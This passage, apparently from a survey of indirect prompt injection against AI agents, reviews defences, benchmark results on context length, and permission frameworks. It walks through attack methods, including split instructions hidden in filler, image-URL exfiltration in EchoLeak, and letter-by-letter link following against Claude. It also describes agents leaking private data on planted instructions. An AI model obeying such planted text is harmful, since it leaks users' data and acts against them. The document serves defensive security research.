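Phan and colleagues' own defence, MINE, doesn't look for attacks. It removes everything that seems unrelated to the user's question before the model reads the context. The software splits the context into pieces of about a sentence and computes an embedding for the question and for each piece. It then gives each piece *i* a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the weights that maximise

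−½ log(1 − cos(q, c)²) − α Σ wᵢ ‖eᵢ − c‖²

Here q is the question's embedding, eᵢ is the embedding of piece *i*, and c is the weighted average of the pieces' embeddings, scaled to length 1. The first term is large when the chosen pieces together are close in meaning to the question. The second term penalises choosing pieces that are far from each other, and α, set to 0.4, controls the size of the penalty. If the question is about architecture, choosing a planted request for a shoe advert lowers the first term and increases the penalty.

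The method starts with equal weights and adjusts them in 20 small steps to increase its objective. The model then receives only the pieces with the highest weights, most relevant first. On Llama 3.2 3B, this lowered the attack success rate in short contexts to 0.5%, compared with 12% without the penalty for scattered pieces. In long contexts, the average rate was at most 1.6% on each of the three models.

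The researchers also built an adaptive attack on Llama 3.1 70B, for which the attacker knew the method and all its settings. The attacker wrote two passages on the document's own topic, with the instruction worked into them, and put one at each end. This attack did better in long contexts against most defences:

| Defence | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Reminder | 61.1% | 98.3% |
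| Sandwich | 16.3% | 39.8% |
| MINE | 4.8% | 23.2% |

Fixed attacks on the sandwich had become slightly less effective as the context got longer, but this attack's success rate against it more than doubled. The attack was built to pass MINE's filter, so an attacker who targeted the sandwich specifically would probably do even better, as Nasr and colleagues did. With MINE, the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 85% to 65%.

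MINE's rise may have occurred because the filter kept five pieces of each short context and 40 of each long one. It would have cut a hostile piece ranked twentieth from a short context but kept it in a long one. A search tool that returns 50 results instead of five creates the same problem. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from other effects of length.

The filter also requires most of the context to be irrelevant to the user's question. That is the case when a user asks what time the Thursday meeting starts. But if the user asks for a summary of all new mail, the attacker's email is as relevant as any other.

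### Longer documents in *LongPIBench*

The benchmark *LongPIBench* tests models on four tasks with documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model reviews a research paper, screens a résumé, reviews a code change or summarises an email thread. The attacker wants it to rate the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, judge the candidate "qualified", approve the code or include a link in the summary. Each task has 100 documents written by GPT-5 and a set of real ones, such as rejected conference submissions and emails from the energy company Enron.

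The most effective hand-written attack impersonated someone in authority, such as the conference's organising committee. Averaged over the four tasks, it produced the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an attack. This shows that an attack in a long document can mislead a recent model, but not that the document's length was responsible.

To test length, the researchers varied how much of a paper the model received. They kept the attack, the system prompt and the model the same, and changed the task only by asking for a judgement on the sections supplied. The success rates were:

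| Defence | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Instruction to ignore planted text | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Markers | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Sandwich | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% |

SecInfer has the model produce several responses using different lines of reasoning. After a detector flags an injection, PromptLocate finds the injected passage and removes it. Meta SecAlign, the preference-trained model, did well on older benchmarks but less well against adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

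As in Phan and colleagues' test, length mattered little where there was no defence. It also mattered little for the defences that had failed when the input was just the abstract. The two defences that had worked on short inputs got much worse on longer ones.

The full-paper column, however, may not come from the controlled test. All seven of its figures equal the averages over all four tasks, which can be calculated from another of the benchmark's tables. For paper review alone, that table gives 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for Meta SecAlign. Using the paper-review figures would make the increases larger, so the direction is probably right, but 78% is not a reliable estimate of the extra text's effect. Between the abstract alone and the abstract with two sections, the increases were six and two points. With 100 papers, chance could account for both.

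*LongPIBench* also compares its results with those of three older benchmarks that use short inputs. Attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B succeeded 0%, 1% and 0% of the time on those benchmarks, and 78% of the time on *LongPIBench*. This is weak evidence about length, because the benchmarks set different tasks. Even without a defence, attacks succeeded 28% of the time on AgentDojo and 98% on *LongPIBench*.

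In AgentDojo, the attacker usually wants an action the user never mentioned, such as a bank transfer, whereas in the paper-review task the attacker wants a particular answer to the user's own question. A model can give the paper a 9 without abandoning the review, and a claim that the paper has won an award looks like information a reviewer might use. Training a model to ignore unrelated commands may not help much against such attacks. The attacks may also differ between the two. According to the benchmark's description, the comparison used one attack throughout, but the comparison's figures match the benchmark's averages for the stronger attack that impersonates an authority.

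### Detectors on long inputs

A planted instruction of 50 tokens makes up a fifth of a 250-token email but only 1% of a 5,000-token report. A detector that classifies the input as a whole has to detect that 1%. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, give this small share as the reason defences designed for short contexts do badly on long ones.

In *LongPIBench*, most detectors either missed a large share of the attacks or flagged a large share of the clean documents. These are the results for four of the nine on synthetic documents:

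| Detector | Clean papers flagged | Attacked papers missed | Clean emails flagged | Attacked emails missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Sentinel | 100% | 0% | 77% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% | 1% | 98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 0% | 85% |

Data Sentinel's perfect record on attacked papers means nothing, since it flagged every clean paper as well.

One remedy is to split the document into segments, check each one, and flag the whole document if any segment looks hostile. The planted text then makes up a larger share of the text being checked, but each clean segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean segments and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, of clean documents with 40 segments. *LongPIBench* found that smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but many more false alarms,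 and that no segment size gave any of the detectors a good balance.

Geng and colleagues' software looks for the parts of a document that contain injected instructions, rather than judging the document as a whole. It gives the context to a separate model, asks that model to follow any instructions in it, and generates a single token. It then removes the parts of the context that received the most attention before the main model reads the rest. Text that is better at making a model obey should also attract more attention, which makes stronger attacks easier to find. In their tests, this brought attack success close to zero and took about 1.8 seconds for a context of several thousand tokens. A README file full of legitimate instructions would be a hard case, since a coding agent may need the sentences that the software removes.

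### Instructions in pieces

Length can also help an attacker hide what the planted text says. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split a malicious instruction into two incomplete parts, added a request to combine them, and surrounded the parts with harmless filler. An automated search then improved the wording over repeated runs of the target agent. The agents worked with email, GitHub or Slack, and an attack succeeded if the agent took an action such as leaking data or deleting a resource.

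To find out what the filler contributed, the researchers compared complete and split instructions, each with and without 8,000 tokens of it. They ran a separate search for every combination. The average success rates on four models were:

| Form of the instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Split into parts | 0.0% | 75.3% |

The row for complete instructions shows that extra text didn't make an ordinary injection more effective on average, which agrees with the results on undefended models elsewhere. The rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.1 but rose from 10% to 19% on Qwen 3.6 27B.

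The results for split instructions were very different, and the experiment doesn't show why. The zero is surprising because a model that can combine two distant parts can certainly combine two adjacent ones. Perhaps a short text containing little besides a split command looks suspicious, and the filler makes it look like a document.

The 75.3% is also higher than it would be for a typical target, because Lee and colleagues chose the four models on which the attack had gained most. Across all seven models they tested, the average with 8,000 tokens of filler was 61.4%. It was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens and 60.8% with 16,000, so more filler didn't always help the attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant model, complied in 8.6% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 14.8% at 16,000.

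The attacker wrote the filler in all of these tests, so they are weak evidence about an agent whose context is long because it has read many honest emails. They do suggest that limiting how much text one stranger can put into the context would help somewhat, though it wouldn't stop the attack entirely. When Lee and colleagues split the parts and 8,000 tokens of filler across separate tool results, the attack still succeeded 40.7% of the time, although they also repeated each part and added a short introduction to encourage the agent to connect them.

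### Where in the context the planted text appears

A longer context has more places where an instruction can appear, and language models don't use all parts of a context equally well. Guo and colleagues put identical text at the start, middle or end of the same web page, file or message. *LongPIBench* did something similar with long documents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested different positions for an attack meant to poison an agent's long-term memory, with a strong form of spotlighting as the defence.

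| Test | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, office tools | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, workplace apps | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| *LongPIBench*, code review | Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| *LongPIBench*, email summary | Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| *Hidden in Memory* | Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 58% | 3% |
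| *Hidden in Memory* | GPT-5.5 | 3% | 8% | 4% |

In the tests by Guo and colleagues and in *LongPIBench*, attacks usually worked at least as well at the end of the context as anywhere else. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same for planted side tasks, which lowered accuracy by an average of 60% at the end of a prompt and 49% at the start. A common explanation is that the last thing a model reads before acting influences it most.

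The results on Kimi K2.6 don't fit that. The attack did badly at both edges of the document and well everywhere inside it, including near the start (61%) and near the end (53%). With spotlighting, text at the edge may stand out as an addition, while text between two ordinary paragraphs looks like part of the document. This is a guess, but it would explain why a defence can change which position works best for the attack.

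It is less clear whether injections work better early or late in an agent's sequence of steps. Guo and colleagues ran 1,440 tests in which the agent read its sources in every possible order, and the order made little difference. In *ToolHazard* (2026), instructions planted at the earliest available step succeeded more often than those planted at later steps, but within a single tool result, instructions in later fields worked better. Early steps may have some of their advantage because agents finish before reaching the later ones, as in Rashidi's study. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which compared text planted in an agent's early and late screenshots, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the late text and Sonnet 3.7 to the early text.

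The kind of source mattered more than any of these factors. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a README or TODO file as when it appeared in a code or data file. The position results are of little use to operators, since an attacker who controls a whole email can put the instruction wherever it works best.

The position of the trusted instructions also matters, and the operator can choose it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that when a program replaced a long context with a summary, a user's side constraints survived less often the earlier they had appeared. If a user starts by telling the inbox assistant never to email anyone outside the company, that rule is in the position where it is least likely to survive. The program can protect such rules by copying them word for word into the new context.

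### Refusals and competence under padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the longest contexts in this research, but it studied harmful requests made directly by the user rather than indirect prompt injection. The researchers gave agents harmful tasks, such as faking a video of two politicians and posting it, as well as harmless ones. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding and recorded how often the agents refused and how much of each task they completed. To make sure that any failures came from the padding, they used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions.

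Refusal rates rose for some models and fell for others as the context got longer. GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens after the request. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but the results section describes a drop by half. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length tested.

Most of the models became less competent as the context grew. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1 nano's score dropped from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast accepts 2 million tokens, but its score fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and was zero at 200,000. DeepSeek V3.1 lost only about ten points. When an agent's performance has degraded this way, its refusals may have little to do with safety. Some models also refused after they had already called tools, and these late refusals made up a larger share of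 Grok 4 Fast's refusals at longer contexts.

Performance also depended on what the padding contained. GPT-4.1 nano did best with passages from novels, slightly worse with encyclopedia articles, worse again with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks that it had been told to ignore. Padding after the request did more damage than padding before it. An agent that collects tool results is in the worse situation, because those results come after the user's request.

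The experiment contained no planted instructions, so it provides only indirect evidence about injection. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests from its user may also refuse fewer from an attacker, but refusal is only part of how models resist injection. In Guo and colleagues' tests, when GPT-5.4 read planted text and the attack failed, the model had explicitly rejected the text in 33% of cases and ignored it in the other 67%. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the text in less than 1% of such cases.

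### Dilution, position and lost competence

The developers of *LongPIBench* name dilution and position as possible reasons why defences get worse with length, and say that their tests can't tell the two apart. Attention gives dilution a precise meaning. The weights that one position gives to all the others add up to 1, so a passage of n tokens that each have a relevance score z receives the share

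n·eᶻ / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over every token in the context. Suppose the user's request and a planted instruction each have 20 tokens with a score of 5, and all other tokens have a score of 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the request and the planted instruction each get about 43% of the attention. With 100,000, each gets about 2.8%.

Both shares shrink, but they remain equal. As long as the scores don't change, extra text can't give the attacker an advantage over the user in this way. That fits the small changes on undefended models and the failure of detectors, which have to pick out the planted text from everything else instead of comparing it with one other instruction. This is only a rough picture, because a real model has many layers and its scores can depend on distance.

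Text that competes for attention is a bigger problem than neutral filler. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with passages that didn't contain the answer to a question, and varied how many of them were on the question's topic. The first on-topic passages they added did most of the damage. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, the first tenth of them caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. On-topic passages get attention scores nearly as high as the passage with the answer, so a few of them take up much of the model's attention. This would explain why descriptions of other tasks hurt GPT-4.1 nano more than random tokens did. An inbox full of requests from colleagues is probably harder for a model than a novel of the same length, though none of these studies tested whether that helps the attacker.

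Position explains some results that dilution doesn't. The sandwich puts the user's question after the data, where extra text can't push it further away, and it held up against fixed attacks on all three of Phan and colleagues' models. The reminder comes before the data and failed on Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues found that a model can rely on closeness to the start of the context, which also suggests that distance matters. But the warning didn't weaken on Qwen3 30B, and the sandwich did weaken against the adaptive attack. Position therefore explains at most part of the results, and its effect depends on the model.

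A model that becomes less competent as the context grows can score better or worse under attack. An agent that can no longer call its tools correctly can't send a password to the attacker, so its attack success rate falls even though it is no better at resisting attacks. The user's task can also suffer more than the attacker's. On Llama 3.2 3B without a defence, the share of correct answers under attack fell from 23% to 9% in the longer contexts, while the attack succeeded 87% of the time in both the shorter and longer ones. A study of context length therefore has to report how well the model does without an attack at each length, because a falling attack success rate could otherwise mean either that the agent resists attacks better or that it has become less competent.

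The evidence gives operators reason to doubt a defence whose developers tested it only on short inputs, especially if it works by detecting or locating the planted text. It does not justify multiplying a model's compliance rate by some factor for every extra 10,000 tokens.

### Lengths and models that nobody has tested

The tests that control for length stop far short of what current models accept, and those that use very long contexts don't involve injection.

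| Study | Longest context | Newest or largest models | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | About 5,800 tokens | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 30B | Injection, same questions at two lengths |
| *LongPIBench*, varying the length | One research paper | Llama 3.1 8B | Injection, same papers at three lengths |
| Lee and colleagues | 16,000 tokens of filler | GPT-5.6 Luna | Injection, with filler from the attacker |
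| Gao and colleagues | 128,000 tokens | Qwen3-Next 80B | Question answering |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | 200,000 tokens of padding, or 800,000 for GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast | Harmful requests from the user |

Phan and colleagues' long contexts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or half a percent of a million-token window. The collapse that Hadeliya and colleagues saw in Grok 4 Fast began at ten times that length or more, so shorter tests would have missed it. Their models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long contexts better.

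Cost is one reason for the gap. An agent's program sends the whole context to the model at every step, so a ten-step run with 800,000 tokens of padding uses about 8 million input tokens, and a study needs hundreds of runs. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped their harmless tasks on GPT-5 at 10,000 tokens of padding partly because of cost. An operator can more cheaply plant test instructions in its own agent's data at the context lengths the agent reaches in normal use.

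## Why the harm depends on what the agent is permitted to do

If a model follows 2% of planted instructions, the harm can range from a nuisance to a serious danger, depending on what the agent's tools can do and whose credentials they use. Computer scientists described this problem decades before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission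 to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to state which authority it was using. Hardy explains that checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to send output there. Hardy's remedy is a *capability*, an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

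Like the compiler, the inbox assistant has permissions that the person instructing it lacks. Its tools use the user's credentials, so it can read the user's mail and send messages from the user's account, while the stranger who wrote the third email can do neither. If the model follows the planted instruction, the mail server receives a valid request from the user's account, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger asked for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

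The compiler did what its code specified every time, whereas an attacker has to persuade a model and usually fails. But an agent can be a confused deputy even if no text fools the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that acts for the user. The extension started its built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check that the click was real, so any other extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have carried out the task.

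The damage a confused deputy can do depends on the authority it holds. In a 1974 paper on the Multics operating system, Saltzer stated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every privileged user should work with the least privilege needed for the job. A year later, Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained that the principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. The Tymshare compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX but could write all of them. Similarly, an assistant that only has to summarise new mail doesn't need permission to send any.

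### The inbox assistant with four sets of permissions

In the earlier example, a service handling 100,000 inbox tasks a day had four cases a day in which the model followed a planted instruction. Suppose that number stays fixed while the assistant's permissions change, and that the instruction planted in the third email is now to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address, delete the original, and report that nothing needs an answer. The attacker can ensure that a reset email exists by requesting a reset for the victim's account on some website.

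| Permissions | What the planted text can achieve | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | A false or incomplete summary | $200 |
| Read and draft | Also a draft to the attacker that contains the reset link, which does nothing until the user sends it | About $2,000 |
| Read and send to anyone | The attacker gets the link and takes over the account; the assistant can also send fraudulent messages to the user's contacts | About $40,000 |
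| Read, send and delete | The same, and the assistant can destroy mail, including the evidence of the theft | More than $40,000 |

The losses are based on the same invented costs as before, $50 for a distorted summary and $10,000 for a leaked password email. The figure for drafts assumes that users fail to notice one bad draft in 20 and send it. A developer who changed only the model would have to cut the compliance rate 200-fold, from 2% to 0.01%, to reduce losses as much as removing `send_mail` does.

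Letting an agent draft emails but not send them is a useful middle position because the user can see the recipient before anything is sent. It works less well for someone who approves fifty drafts in one sitting. Permission to delete adds two kinds of harm. Deletion can hide a theft, for instance by removing the password reset email and the website's warning about a new login, which gives the attacker more time. It can also do damage without any theft, since an assistant that could read and delete but not send could still empty a mailbox.

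All four sets let the assistant read the entire mailbox. Limiting `read_mail` to messages from the last day would stop it from reading old tax records, but it wouldn't protect the reset email, because the attacker can request that email just before the attack.

A fixed compliance rate is a simplification, since the rate depends on the request. An attacker who knew the assistant couldn't send mail would ask for something else. The comparison also assumes that the summary appears as plain text. If the program displaying it loads images, the assistant that can only read and summarise may leak data too.

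### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for whether an agent can leak data. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

An attacker can steal data from an agent that meets all three conditions. If the operator removes any one of them, the theft fails. The inbox assistant meets all three with only two tools, because `read_mail` exposes it to both private data and untrusted content.

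The ability to send data out is the hardest condition to recognise. Any tool that can make a web request provides it, including one that loads an image or offers the user a link to click. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed reported leaks by blocking the route data takes out, not by making the model resist injected instructions. But vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers, because no single supplier controls the combination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to combine one supplier's tool that reads private files with another's that posts to the web.

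The test covers only data theft, but an agent that deletes files, makes a payment or writes a false summary can do harm without sending private data to anyone. Willison acknowledges this gap in the series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025) and welcomes a rule from Meta that partly fills it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also names three properties. An agent has property A if it can process untrustworthy inputs, B if it can access sensitive systems or private data, and C if it can change state or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session, which lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a task needs all three, a human or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

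Meta's own example is an email assistant, which can comply in three ways. It can read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It can run without any sensitive data, such as in a test environment, which removes B. Or it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a human has checked the draft, which restricts C. With a real inbox, an assistant is useless without the user's mail, and one that read only trusted senders' mail would miss new customers, so most operators would have to restrict what the assistant sends.

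The two tests give different answers on several attacks:

| Attack | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant forwards a password email | Covered | Covered |
| An assistant that can delete but not send destroys mail | Missed | Covered |
| A coding agent pays for a fake licence key | Missed | Covered, if its wallet counts as a sensitive system |
| An agent with no private data posts spam on public sites | Missed | Missed |
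| The assistant gives a false summary | Missed | Missed |

Meta acknowledges the last two gaps. It lists spam and misinformation in an agent's response among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

Willison first praised the rule, but later also objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". One of those pairs, untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state, can do harm without any private data, he argued. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

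Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule then depends on how an operator defines "sensitive". An operator might not classify a public wiki as sensitive, even though someone could use it to publish instructions for a company's staff. An operator who misjudges one system in this way can count only two of the rule's three properties in an agent that is still dangerous.

It is also unclear whether Meta's rule covers an agent's own memory. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary with the same title as Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, which would matter for agents that keep notes. In the Trojan Hippo tests by Das and colleagues, one email could cause a leak 100 sessions later. Someone who looked only at newly arrived text would have thought the later session had no untrustworthy input.

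Under the rule, context length also affects the third factor. An agent that starts a new context for each email can avoid having all three properties at once. An agent that works through 200 emails, some web pages and a payroll file in one context will probably acquire all three, and the attacker's text will still be in that context when it opens the payroll file. Meta does allow an agent to change its properties partway through, so it can browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text it picked up while browsing then cannot make it send the internal data out.

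Human supervision is the weakest part of the rule. Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning without thinking, and Anthropic has measured how often this happens. Willison (2026) describes the test in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. While using a coding agent, 1,053 paid testers each received a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's auto mode, which decides on such requests without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

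Anthropic has also used auto mode to argue that some agents can keep all three properties of the trifecta. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 injection scenarios on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, and it could be higher if attempts at the same scenario tended to fail together. Willison wants more independent tests and describes an attack that might succeed. A software project tells the agent to run a helper package before its tests, and the package steals the data. The command looks like ordinary development work, so a check on the command may miss the attack. An agent that couldn't reach any valuable data would be safe even if it ran the package.

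### Four demonstrated leaks

Researchers have demonstrated data leaks in many deployed products. In the four cases below, they attacked test accounts or their own data, and no one has reported criminals using the same flaws.

| Case | Entry point | Permission used | What leaked | Permission whose absence would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email from outside the company | Reading company data; loading images | Private data in Copilot's context | Loading images through a server that contacts outside addresses |
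| GitHub MCP, 2025 | Bug report on a public project | Reading private projects; writing to a public one | Salary, relocation plans, details of private projects | Access to the other projects during that task |
| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | Planted text that the agent reads | Emailing the user without approval | Links for downloading the user's files | Outside images in those emails |
| Claude's web tool, 2026 | Web page | Following links on pages it had opened | Name, home city and employer | Following those links |

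Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the research group Aim Labs extracted data from Copilot with one email. The email's instructions, addressed to the human recipient, were to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. The email never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through. It repeated the instructions under several headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions.

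Copilot could send the data out without a tool like `send_mail`. When its answer included an image whose address contained the data, the employee's browser requested that address automatically. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by having Copilot remove outside links from its answers, but Copilot missed links written in a less common format. Microsoft also restricted the page to loading images from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams domain, hosted a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to that service, which passed the data to the attacker's server.

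The employee didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Ravia compares the email to a program without privileges that uses a privileged program to reach protected data, which is Hardy's confused deputy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, before the details came out in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) found no reports of real attacks.

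Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public code project on GitHub. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Milanta and Beurer-Kellner connected Claude 4 Opus to a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private projects. They then filed an issue on the game. In the text Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they wrote that the author deserved more recognition and asked for someone to read the README files of all the author's projects. When the user asked the agent to look at the game's open issues, it read the private projects and published information from them in a proposed change to the public project.

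The attacker could write to the public project but couldn't read the private ones, while the agent's credentials allowed both. The user had asked about only one project, so a credential for that project alone would have been enough. Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one project and points out that the tool worked as intended. The program running the agent asked for approval of each tool call by default, but many users choose to allow every call.

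GitHub (2025) later began to scan tool calls involving public projects for credentials, and named prompt injection as one reason. The scan should catch a leaked access key, but it probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, because a salary and a plan to move to South America aren't credentials.

In May 2026, researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from outside sites, and when the user opened such an email, the image request carried data to the attacker. Willison explains that the data could include links for downloading the user's stored files without a login. Files could therefore leak even though the agent emailed only its own user, which fits Meta's advice to let an agent write only to trusted recipients.

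Claude's chat product stores facts about its users and can open web pages. Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't leak private data by having Claude build an address out of it. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for the model to identify its user by following the links that spelled out the user's name.

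Every address on the site was fixed in advance, and the order of the visits revealed the secret. Each request selected one of 26 links, one for each letter, so a ten-letter name took ten requests. Paul showed the text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to find. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

Several leaks went through destinations that the operator had approved. EchoLeak used Teams. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to upload files to Anthropic's servers, which were on the agent's list of permitted sites. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's access key, so the files went into the attacker's account. In 2025, researchers bought an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted and received customer data there. An agent that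 is permitted to contact a site can therefore send data to anyone who can collect it from that site. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak of work tickets and documents that also got past an organisation's restrictions on web search.

### Attacks by criminals

There is much less evidence of real damage. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents this way. The fake Python documentation that Zscaler found was part of a live campaign, with instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. It reached agents through a search result and needed them to have permission to spend cryptocurrency. Mascellino describes payments by models that included versions of Llama and Gemini, but these took place in Zscaler's own tests. An agent without a wallet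 could have read the same page without losing anything. The scam didn't involve private data, so an operator who had checked only for the lethal trifecta could have missed it.

The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals still find other methods easier, but it is weaker evidence when attacks leave few traces. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to the attacker. The request carrying the data came from the agent's servers, not the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the user's browser and the monitoring at the user's company might therefore have recorded nothing. The company running the agent could still find such a request in its logs.

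### Harm through text alone

An operator can take away every tool and the model will still produce text. If the program that displays the text renders links or images, a model that can only read data may still leak it, as EchoLeak showed. Displaying only plain text prevents leaks by that route, but the text can still be wrong.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. In the help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that a planted instruction could still affect the "behavior or accuracy of a response". Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, had earlier given the example of an attacker who biases an agent's opinion while it shops for the user. The two models that judged the fake DeBank site legitimate in Zscaler's test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could have done harm even without access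 to a wallet, because a user who believed them might have connected a real wallet to the site.

The damage from false text depends on what its reader can do. Suppose the third email makes the inbox assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant can't make payments, but the user can, and may send the next one to the attacker. The user is then the confused deputy, and the operator can't take away the user's authority to pay. The user might still notice something odd or call the supplier, which is one reason to expect less harm from a false summary than from an agent that pays on its own.

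Limiting an agent to text output no longer prevents harm when another program acts on the text. The advert checker that Unit 42 described only had to approve or reject a page. If the advertising platform publishes whatever the checker approves, an approval has the same effect as a tool call. An operator assessing what an agent is permitted to do therefore has to include the permissions of every program that acts on its answers.

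## Restricting tools and permissions for each task

An inbox assistant that can never send mail is safer, but sometimes the user wants it to send something, so the operator can set permissions separately for each task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks it to do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. The agent only needs enough access to the user's account to open one page and write in one box.

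If the operator stated this limit only in the system prompt, the model would follow it most of the time, and an attacker could search for the exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program and putting a *reference monitor* around it, which is code outside the model that must approve every action before it happens. Nothing the agent reads can expand what the monitor allows.

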